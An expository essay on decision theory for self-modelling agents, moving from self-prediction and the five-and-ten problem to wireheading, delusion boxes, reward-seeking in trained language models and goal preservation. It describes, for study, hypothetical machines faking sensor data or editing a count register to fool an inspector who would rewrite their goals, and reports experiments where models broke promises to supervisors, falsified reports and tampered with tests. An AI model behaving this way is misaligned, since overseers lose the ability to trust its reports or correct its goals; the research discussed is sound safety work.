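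Part of the puzzle is easy to resolve, because the machine deduces its choice by working out both scores, so it has already compared them by the time it knows what it will do. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes a man who calculates slowly. His preferences are settled and he only has to finish a sum when a faster friend announces which option he will choose. He can accept the prediction because the friend has only completed a calculation that he had already decided to follow. Cases are harder when the prediction comes from a source other than that calculation, or becomes an input to the comparison.

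### Conditioning on an action that will not happen

Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what doing it would be evidence for, scores an action *a* by the expected utility conditional on *a*:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]=\sum_{o}U(o)\,\frac{P(o\text{ and }a)}{P(a)}$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. If the machine is certain that it will refit, the probability of keeping the old press is 0, and so is the probability of keeping it and making 100 clips a day. Every fraction in the score for keeping the press is then 0/0, so the score is undefined and the machine can't confirm that refitting is better. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows its own behaviour in this way can't calculate the expected utility of the actions it knows it won't take.

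A tiny probability would avoid this. If the machine gave keeping the press one chance in a million, the top and bottom of each fraction would shrink in proportion and the score would still be 1,000. Gaifman credits the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general observation that one can redistribute probability among the actions without changing any of these conditional probabilities, as long as every action keeps a probability above zero.

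One could also stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) trace this approach to Frank Ramsey, who thought one could have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*. The machine could then expect to make 100 clips a day if it keeps the old press, while being sure that it won't keep it. But the ratio no longer determines that expectation, so some other constraint has to rule out absurd ones.

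### The crowding-out thesis

Other philosophers deny that an agent predicts its choice at all while deliberating. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among.
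- **Strong thesis:** an agent does not assign any probabilities to those options.

A machine that thought it was 70% likely to refit would satisfy the weak thesis but violate the strong one. Even the strong thesis rules out only unconditional probabilities, so the machine could still believe that if it chose to refit, the refit would have an 80% chance of success.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the slogan but considers this weak thesis false. He gives a counterexample that he calls trivial: an agent choosing between A and B is normally certain that it will do one or the other, which is already a prediction with probability 1. He also objects that the formulation confuses probability 0 with impossibility. In an endless run of fair coin tosses, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to. His own weak thesis is that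 the agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, whatever its probability. This would not prevent the 0/0 problem by itself, because a serious possibility can have probability 0. Levi's strong thesis prevents it because the agent uses conditional probabilities without assigning any probabilities to the acts.

### Betting on one's own choice

The main arguments for the strong thesis start from the idea that an agent's bets reveal its probabilities. An agent that will pay up to 2 for a bet that returns 5 if it rains gives rain a probability of 40%. Spohn argued in 1977 that this way of inferring probabilities fails for an agent's own acts.

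Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth 10, or B, which is worth 9. Left alone, it does A. Now somebody offers it a side bet that pays 5 if it does B. If it buys the bet for a price *C* and then does B, it ends up with 9 + 5 − *C*, which is more than 10 whenever *C* is below 4. It will therefore pay almost 4 for the bet, as though B had a probability of 80%. But the agent was going to do A until the offer arrived. The bet has changed the act it was supposed to measure, and a bet of a different size would give a different answer:

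| Bet pays, if the agent does B | Price at which the bet stops being worth buying | Apparent probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% |

If these prices measured a probability, the last column would be the same in every row. Spohn concludes that the agent's willingness to bet depends only on whether the net gain is large enough to make B the better act.

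Rabinowicz objects that the agent should pay almost 4 only if it is certain that it will do B after buying the bet, which requires it to be certain that it will act rationally. The weak thesis rules out that certainty for an agent that can work out which act is rational. He then repairs the argument by supposing only that the agent thinks it would probably do B after buying the bet. The offer still makes B more probable, so the bet still changes the probability it is meant to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no betting rates for the options it is deliberating about, but he concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. The decision theorist James Joyce agrees that such probabilities are hard to measure but denies that this makes them incoherent.

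This reply seems right unless one defines probability in terms of betting. In Ramsey's model, a degree of belief is a disposition to accept certain gambles. Liu and Price show that an agent in this model cannot have a degree of belief about its present choice, because a gamble on that choice only adds a reward to one of the options.

### Levi's vacuity argument

Levi's argument also uses bets, but its conclusion is about what would happen to the theory of rational choice:

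1. If an agent is certain that it won't take an option, that option is not available to it.
2. If an agent has probabilities for its options and uses them to price bets, it must be certain that it will take one of the best options.
3. So only the best options are available.
4. The rule "choose a best option" then never excludes anything available, so it is empty.
5. A theory of rational choice should sometimes exclude an available option, so the agent should not have such probabilities.

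To support the second step, Levi considers a bet that costs *C* and pays 5 if the agent does A, the better act. With A and B as before, doing A is worth 15 − *C* with the bet and 10 without it, while doing B is worth 9 − *C* with the bet and 9 without it. If *C* is at most 5, no option is worth more than doing A with the bet. So the agent will pay as much as 5 for a bet that returns 5, which makes sense only if it is certain of winning.

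Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to take a package without being willing to take each part of it. A motorist behind a slow lorry may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. An agent that doubts it will do A should likewise refuse to pay 5 for the bet. Levi answers that the agent in the example controls all four packages, so this doubt does not arise. If the agent decides on the bet separately, then it is not choosing between A and B at that moment, and Levi agrees that it may assign them probabilities. He also says that an agent could coherently assign probabilities to its options, provided it did not use them to calculate expected utilities, but he thinks such probabilities would be useless.

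The first step looks weaker to me than the second, and Rabinowicz grants it only for the sake of argument. Because refitting scores higher, the clip machine is certain that it won't keep the old press. If keeping it had scored best, at 1,200, the machine would have kept it. In that sense keeping the press was available, and the rule did exclude it. Levi needs a stricter sense of "available", and a deterministic maximiser has little reason to adopt it.

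### Whether the probabilities would be useful

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on bets. A decision maker chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is, so there is no point in giving it probabilities for its own acts.

Rabinowicz answers that an agent would need a reason to discard such probabilities. If the clip machine's log shows that it orders wire on 90% of Mondays, the log is no less informative when Monday comes and the machine starts to decide. The probabilities might also let the machine spend less time on options it has rarely chosen. And they help explain why some agents waver. In one example, a man believes that Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting for him in one of two towns. The more he inclines towards one town, the more likely it becomes that Death is there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other. Spohn responds that Rabinowicz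 is treating decision theory as a theory of how deliberation unfolds, a role it was never suited to.

Joyce goes further and argues that deliberation requires these probabilities. As Liu and Price describe his model, the agent becomes more confident that it will decide on A as A comes to look better than the alternatives, and it has decided once it is certain. The belief makes itself true, so it is not wishful thinking. Joyce and Spohn disagree about whether an agent has a forecast of its present choice, but they agree that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

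Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), argues that the strong thesis would also leave gaps in an agent's beliefs about other things. Suppose a man is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the thesis, he cannot assign a probability to her worrying. Likewise, a clip machine deciding whether to order wire could not assign a probability to a delivery tomorrow. Hájek adds that some comparisons seem obvious even during deliberation. Someone reading a menu can judge that he is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. And if he had been estimating what an unidentified agent would choose, it would be odd for his estimates to vanish when he learnt that he was that agent.

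Defenders of the thesis sometimes appeal to free will, but Hájek thinks this argument would also rule out predictions by onlookers. Onlookers can regard somebody as free and still assign probabilities to what that person will do.

### Looking through the question

*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) defends a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on betting. It first argues that gaps in belief are ordinary. For example, a detective who was 75% confident that the butler did it, and who has spent the afternoon thinking about new evidence, is no longer 75% confident but has not yet reached a new figure. Deliberation is also a way of updating beliefs, so it can leave the same sort of gap.

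That would make the gap depend on speed, and a fast enough agent would not have one. Liu and Price's deeper argument uses what philosophers call transparency. When somebody asks me whether I believe it is raining, I consider whether it is raining rather than examining my mind for evidence of a belief. Richard Moran extends this to action. If I ask myself what I am going to do now, I normally answer by considering what I have most reason to do. Liu and Price conclude that while I am deciding, my knowledge of what I will do has to come from the decision, which displaces any forecast based on evidence about me. In their example, a guest house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order toast today, and while the guest is deciding, the second question just repeats the first.

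They allow that an agent could carry a phone that predicts the agent's choices as the agent makes them. They think the question of whether the agent and the phone together form a single agent is partly verbal. They argue that much of the dispute with Joyce is also verbal, because Joyce treats an intention as a kind of belief and Levi does not.

I think this argument settles more about people than about the clip machine, because Liu and Price are discussing agents that take responsibility for what they do and believe. In a machine, one program could contain a module that forecasts from the log and another that compares expected utilities. Transparency doesn't stop such a machine from storing a probability for its present choice, but the argument does explain why the comparing module shouldn't treat that probability as a reason.

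### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

Gaifman generalises this restriction in his acyclicity principle, under which an agent's reasons for choosing A may refer to A and to the other options, but not to its own act of choosing. The one exception is signalling, as when somebody goes to the airport to meet a friend so that the friend will know he chose to come.

Gaifman argues for the rule on grounds of coherence and uses paradoxes to show what happens without it. In one, Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend money. Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns her that he probably won't repay it, and also predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's, giving Cassandra's a weight that depends on Cassandra's record. With a weight of 80%, Gaifman's figures give lending an expected utility of about −0.9, against 0 for refusing, so Eve should refuse.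 But refusing would falsify the prediction about her and reduce Cassandra's weight to, say, 70%. Lending would then have an expected utility of about +0.4, so Eve should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction, raise the weight again, and make refusing better, so Eve will regret either choice as soon as she makes it.

Under the acyclicity principle, Eve may use the warning about her friend but not the prediction about herself, so she refuses. The prediction can go into Cassandra's record afterwards. The principle implies Spohn's ban on assigning probabilities to one's present options, because an estimate of how likely one is to choose A refers to the act of choosing. But Gaifman considers such probabilities harmless as long as their values do not affect the deliberation.

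The principle restricts agents that treat their own choices as evidence, like the identical machines that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Gaifman calls their reasoning circular, because a machine that concludes its twin will cooperate can then do better by defecting. He would accept the reasoning only given independent evidence that the two machines' actions are correlated, and he thinks that evidence would have to be very strong. The principle would also restrict an agent whose choice is evidence about its own utility function.

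### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe a case in which an agent's prediction of its own choice affects how it compares its options and leads it to choose wrongly. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It has its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

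This looks safe, because taking the $10 really would pay $10. But let *S* be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0", and consider the following argument:

1. Suppose there is a proof of *S*.
2. With enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5.
3. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of *S* is true as well.
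5. So if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true.

The agent can prove all of this about itself. By Löb's theorem, anything that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. The agent therefore finds a proof of *S* and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, because "taking the $10 yields nothing" is vacuously true if the agent never takes the $10. More time to think doesn't help, because the proof depends on the agent searching for long enough.

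A person who knows that she will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about what would happen if she took the $5. In the online discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski notes that this does her no harm, because she is making the right choice anyway. The agent, however, has an absurd belief about the option it ought to take, and because it never tries that option, it never finds out that the belief is absurd.

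### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to make the agent occasionally choose an option at random. Taking the $10 would then have a positive probability, and the agent would sometimes see it pay $10. But a random action could be disastrous, such as shutting the agent down permanently, and taking an option by chance may have a different result from taking it deliberately. The randomness also has to be real, because an agent that only pretended to be uncertain would have a belief that its behaviour didn't support.

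The agent could act at random with only a tiny probability, or it could learn from simulations of worlds in which the random draw came out differently. Garrabrant objects that this works only if the rest of the world does not respond to what the agent does in those other cases. The randomness in effect lets something outside the agent set its action, which brings back the boundary between agent and world that embedded agents lack.

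He illustrates the difficulty with twins that run the same code. Each faces the five-and-ten choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose each twin disregards proofs about its own action because there is always some chance that it will act randomly. Each can still prove that the twins will match, which favours the $10. But by a Löb-style argument, each can also prove that the other will take the $5, which makes the $10 look worthless. If each takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict, both end up with the $5, and the proof about the other twin comes out true.

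Another repair, the chicken rule, has the agent do something else whenever it proves that it will take a particular action. If its proof system is sound, it can never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. This blocks the bad argument about the $10, and Garrabrant says that with enough time the agent will prove the correct statement about both bills. The drawback is that the agent can never prove in advance what it will do. The rule also depends on the agent recognising every proof about its action. A prover that doesn't draw all the obvious consequences might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take 5", in which case the rule wouldn't trigger and the problem would return.

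Both repairs in effect build Levi's weak thesis into the agent. Random exploration makes every option a real possibility, and the chicken rule stops the agent from ruling out any option by proof. An engineer could instead give the agent a fixed division between itself and the world, so that it reasons about its own action differently from everything else. The agent would then take the $10, but it would be dualistic again.

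### Later choices

These arguments mostly concern the choice an agent is making now. Levi allows an agent to predict its later choices just as it predicts other people's, and Spohn came to accept this too. Gaifman's principle also permits reasons that refer to past or future choices.

An agent often has to predict its own later choices to evaluate its current options. The clip machine, for example, can't score a refit today without some expectation about whether tomorrow it will pick the slow feed or the fast one, which jams.

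A large enough bet on tomorrow's feed would give the machine a motive to pick the one it had bet on, so the betting argument might seem to threaten these predictions too. Rabinowicz considers a way round this, in which the machine forgets the bet as soon as it has made it. The bet can then no longer affect tomorrow's choice, so its price can show how likely the machine thinks each feed is. This doesn't work for a present choice, because the machine has no time to forget the bet before choosing.

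The strong thesis can rule out predictions of later choices as well as present ones. If the machine believes that it will make the same choice next Monday as it makes today, then a probability for Monday's choice implies one for today's, which the thesis forbids. This could happen often to a machine that runs the same program every day. But the thesis allows conditional predictions, which are all that Self-AIXI needs. The machine can still estimate what it will do next Monday if it refits today, and what it will do if it doesn't.

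Predicting one's later conduct can still be a different kind of mistake. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who comes into some money and predicts, on good evidence, that he will gamble it away. His mistake is to speculate about conduct that is his to decide. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, compares a runner who has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions with one who has a 30% chance of winning a marathon place by lottery. The chances are equal, but only the first runner can improve hers by deciding to train. Vavova doesn't conclude that the first runner should ignore her record, which might give her a reason to find support before she starts. The clip machine can use a forecast in the same way. If it predicts from its log that it will pick the fast feed tomorrow, it can disconnect the fast feed today.

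## Following a utility function and wanting its output

A clip machine that can forecast its own choices can also forecast its own scores, because its utility function is a program running inside the machine. It could therefore pursue either of two different goals, making as many clips as it can or making its utility function return as high a number as possible.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. In the same way, a machine that wants clips uses its utility function to compare possible futures, while the goal of a machine that wants a high score mentions the function.

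### Editing the count register

Suppose the machine discovers a command that can write any number into the count register. Running it would idle the press for about an hour, so the factory would make 96 clips that day instead of 100.

A machine that wants clips applies its utility function to each day it imagines. The day with the edit has 96 clips and scores 96, while the day without it scores 100, so the machine leaves the register alone. It might even guard the register, since a wrong count could lead it to order too little wire.

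A machine that wants a high score predicts what number the function will return that evening. If the function copied the register, the machine could write a million there and expect a score of a million, so it would make the edit. The clip machine's function estimates output from all the percepts, and camera images of 96 clips would contradict the edited register. A score-seeking machine would have to fake the images and the stock levels too, or rewrite the function. More sensors make the faking harder, but they give the machine no reason to prefer real clips.

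Before the machine found the command, nobody could have told from its behaviour which goal it had, because making clips was the best way to get a high score. The two goals lead to different plans only once the machine knows it can write to the register. A machine whose model of the factory left out the cabinet would keep making clips whichever goal it had.

### Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

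In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey described an agent that uses its utility function in this way, and called it an observation-utility maximiser to contrast it with a reinforcement learner. A reinforcement learner, as Dewey defines it, picks the action *a* that maximises the total reward it expects to receive up to some horizon *m*:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t+1}+r_{t+2}+\dots+r_m \mid h_t,a\,\right]$$

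An observation-utility maximiser picks the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(h_m)\mid h_t,a\,\right],$$

where $h_m$ is the entire history up to the horizon and *U* is the utility function the agent has now. The reinforcement learner has to predict which numbers will arrive in its percepts, and it favours anything that raises them. The other agent applies *U* to the imagined history itself. If that history includes typing a million into a register, *U* can take the typing into account and give the history a low score. The agent sees no gain in tampering because it doesn't ask what some future signal will be.

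Dewey objects that reinforcement learning discards everything in a history except the rewards, so it cannot express any final goal other than reward. *Universal agents and utility functions* illustrates this by picturing AIXI's computation as an attempt to raise some bars on a screen. AIXI cannot connect the bars to any pattern in the world, and it will use whatever means it has to raise them.

The protection Dewey's design gives depends on what *U* takes as input. If *U* adds up the rewards in the history, the observation-utility maximiser is just a reinforcement learner. If *U* counts the clips that appear in camera images, faked images will raise its value too. Using *U* removes the agent's motive to tamper with the function's output, but may leave a motive to tamper with its inputs.

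### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can control their own inputs. They place an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a program, and the box runs that program on the incoming percept before passing the result to the agent. The box starts with a program that changes nothing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as the argument requires that the box exists. They then consider four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future:

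| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each percept | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those percepts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids using it constantly |

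The reinforcement learner has to be fairly sure of the box before it gives up honest work. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it can earn honestly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since the reward will be 1 if the box is there. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes a full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

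$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A clip machine that gets reward in proportion to its output, and makes 100 of a possible 150 clips a day, has $\bar r=2/3$. It will start faking its reward by the time it is more than 75% sure that the reward comes from the box.

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for every step it has to wait. If reaching the goal takes four steps and faking the evidence with the box takes one, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above one-eighth. The agent applies its utility function to imagined histories, as Dewey recommends, but the function depends only on percepts, so it gives a faked percept the same value as a real one.

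The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for percepts it wrote itself, because they reveal nothing about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents care about some inner value and have no inherent interest in their environment. They argue for these results but do not claim to have proved them all rigorously.

A deluded agent can still act to protect its code. Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's code and, in a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that does nothing useful and receives no reward. A reinforcement learner that knows its environment then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. The learner fakes its reward but still reads the rest of each percept, so a clip machine of this kind would keep watching for forklifts.

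### Utility functions over a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tries to remove the attraction of delusion by computing utility in two steps. The agent first uses its record of actions and percepts to find the program *q* that best explains the record. It then scores the states of the world that *q* describes. The agent can't be certain which states really occurred, so it averages over them:

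$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

Here *z* is a possible history of the model's hidden states, such as the true number of clips in the tray each day.

Suppose the clip machine has left the press off all day and set its cameras to show a tray of 150 clips. The record includes both commands, so the model attributes the images to the second command and gives nearly all its probability to an empty tray, which makes the day's utility close to 0. Hibbard stresses that the record has to include actions, because otherwise the agent couldn't take account of having blinded itself.

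Hibbard proves that an agent of this design avoids delusion in a small artificial world. Three hidden true-or-false variables go through a fixed cycle, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent can observe two of the variables and gets utility for matching the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but never does, because it would then miss the wrong values and its guesses would get worse.

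This example does not cover all agents with model-based utility functions. It also depends on the disturbances. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would place no extra value on accurate percepts. It would still have no reason to prefer false ones, since its utility would depend on matching the real variable.

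*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes utility functions over states of the environment, internal states of the agent, observations and actions, and these categories can be used to classify the goals in these examples. A paperclip maximiser has a goal over the environment, and a video game player that values the sight of a high score has a goal over observations. A robot that cares only about being happy has a goal over its internal states, and one that only wants to twitch has a goal over its actions. Some agents combine these, such as a person who wants to improve the world but refuses to take certain actions to do so. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner has a goal over observations, while the score-seeking clip machine has one over its internal states.

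The classification assumes a boundary between agent and environment, which an embedded machine doesn't have. The number the clip machine's utility function returns is also a physical state of some memory in the factory. Wanting that number to be high is therefore a goal about a small part of the world, and a model-based utility function could express it as easily as a goal about clips. Hibbard's method stops an agent from gaining by deceiving itself about whatever it wants, but someone still has to make sure that it wants clips rather than a high number in memory.

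### Finding clips in a changing model

Defining utility in terms of the agent's model is difficult because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned that model. Hibbard's solution is to give the agent specifications, such as descriptions, images or measurements, which the agent matches to structures in the model as it learns. For example, a utility function might assign 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find John Smith and his health in its model.

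A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match later. The match can also change, because the agent keeps revising its model. Hibbard accepts that the approach won't work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work there.

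de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines what happens when a revision removes the things a goal refers to. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of states and objects that an agent's model contains. Consider an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better model of the room but no way to work out how much it likes any state of it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

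AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts, which stay the same however much its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since people care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. A goal about the world is harder to satisfy through such manipulation, but it can stop referring to anything when the agent's model changes.

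De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal. The agent looks for a map φ that assigns to each state *s* of the new model a probability for each state *s′* of the old one, and then scores the new states by their old counterparts:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find the map, the agent also looks for a second map in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, and translate back to get nearly the result the original model would predict. This should work starting from either model, and the two models should also predict similar percepts.

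De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns the corridor has five cells. The best map that de Blanc's program found in ten attempts matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The agent therefore gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else, as one would expect.

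A different goal would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about one half, although standing in the middle cell would not have half satisfied the original goal. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

### When the agent revises what it is

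The method can compare the two models only if they have the same actions and percepts. De Blanc treats these as fixed properties of the agent's body and leaves open what to do if somebody replaces its sensors or motors. An embedded agent's beliefs about its own body can change even without such a replacement, because its body is part of the world it models.

Suppose a clip machine's utility function counts only "clips that I make", and the machine takes "I" to refer to the cabinet next to the third press. It then learns that the same program is running in a second factory. This matters only if "I" means the program, because then the second factory's clips count too, and the machine has a reason to send its wire there if the presses are faster. The machine might instead learn that its commands come from a computer across the road and that the cabinet only relays them. It would then have to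 decide whether "I" had ever referred to the cabinet.

More facts about the two factories would not settle the question, because the designer never had to choose between the cabinet and the program. The ordinary clip machine doesn't have this problem. Its function counts all the clips made that day without referring to the machine, so its goal is well defined even if the machine is completely wrong about what it is.

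### Whether trained agents want reward

Dewey argues that reinforcement learners maximise expected reward by definition. This is true of AIXI, but Alex Turner argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that this description is the wrong way to think about agents trained with rewards. During training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the resulting agent need not represent reward or care about it. An agent rewarded for making clips could end up wanting clips, or something else that correlated with clips in training.

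Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it chose the reward over the pizza. A note from 2023 limits his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't require it to plan with a model of the world.

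In an online exchange with Turner, Demski agreed that "by definition" was a false explanation of the problem. His own explanation is that training cannot correct it. An agent that accurately models the process that gives reward, and aims at whatever that process rewards, will do at least as well in training as an equally competent agent that wants clips. No reward or penalty can therefore steer training from the first agent towards the second.

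Turner replied that timing could matter. If an agent first comes to care about something like making diamonds, and only later learns how its training works, it may already be performing so well that training barely strengthens any interest in reward. Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. He thought deep networks might contain all the competing tendencies from the start, so the order of the evidence would make little difference. He conceded that this might be truer of language models than of other agents trained by reinforcement.

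Experiments on language models now bear on this dispute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. As with the clip machine before it found the edit command, ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal reward-seeking, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intended, so Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs.

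They did this by training models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because a model given the same information in a prompt might disbelieve it or suspect a test. They trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while the developer's leadership prefers double, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they adopt opposite styles. The documents had to give the grader and somebody else conflicting preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

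The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results for four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models became more likely to side with the grader during training. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and the developer's leadership, changed comparatively little.

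In another experiment, the documents set finishing a task against honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task, and the researchers recorded how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

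In both conditions, the model had also learned that the developer's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Results were similar in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests. In Redwood's version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In its version of Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

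These results support Demski's worry more than Turner's optimism, at least for this kind of training. Højmark and colleagues argue, much as Demski does, that training cannot penalise a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that steering the model against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. However, the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the rise was weaker or uncertain on some tests. The results also do not rule out Turner's suggestion about timing, because nobody had first tried to give the model other values for training to preserve.

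Few of the tests offered the choice in Turner's definition between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. In one example that came close, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues selected this example by hand, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

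Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. A clip machine that wanted only clips could behave like a reward-seeker if an inspector read the register every evening and rewrote the utility function of any machine with a low count. It would edit the register to stop the inspector from rewriting its utility function, then go back to making clips.

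## When a self-modelling agent would change its own utility function

The clip machine edited its register to fool the inspector because a rewritten machine would have made fewer clips. The same reasoning applies when the machine can rewrite the file itself. If it considers replacing its utility function with one that counts staples, it can judge the change only by its present function. A machine that wanted staples would make few clips, so the replacement scores badly.

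Several researchers have turned this reasoning into a general argument that agents preserve their goals. How well the argument works depends on how the agent evaluates possible futures, how well it chooses, and whether others respond to its goal.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment and doesn't have to be very good. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and the utility function. In the typical case, utility is the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life, allowing for the resources its computations use.

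The searcher tries out candidate rewrites and looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{run this rewrite now})\;>\;u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching})$$

When the machine finds a proof, it runs the rewrite, which can replace everything, including the proof searcher. The machine could instead keep its present program and find a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to install the change.

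Both sides of the inequality use the machine's current utility function. A Gödel machine built to make clips could install a faster scheduling program. But before installing a utility function that always returns 1, it would have to prove that doing so was the best way to make clips. Hibbard quotes a later paper in which Schmidhuber says that a rewrite of the utility function must be provably "useful according to the present utility function".

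The Gödel machine passes up any improvement that it can't prove useful, because it lacks either the axioms or the time. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it would never prove any rewrite useful, and Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about successors that also act on proofs. These limits make the machine too cautious, but they don't put its goal at risk, because its designer made proof a condition of every change.

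### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function even without such a rule. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that a change to an agent's own software affects everything the agent does afterwards. A faster algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, while a subtle change to its goal will do lasting harm by its present standards. On this account, an agent that can foresee these effects will build a detailed model of itself before it changes anything, in order to protect its goal. It will also try to state that goal clearly, so that when its later versions modify themselves, their changes serve the goal it has now.

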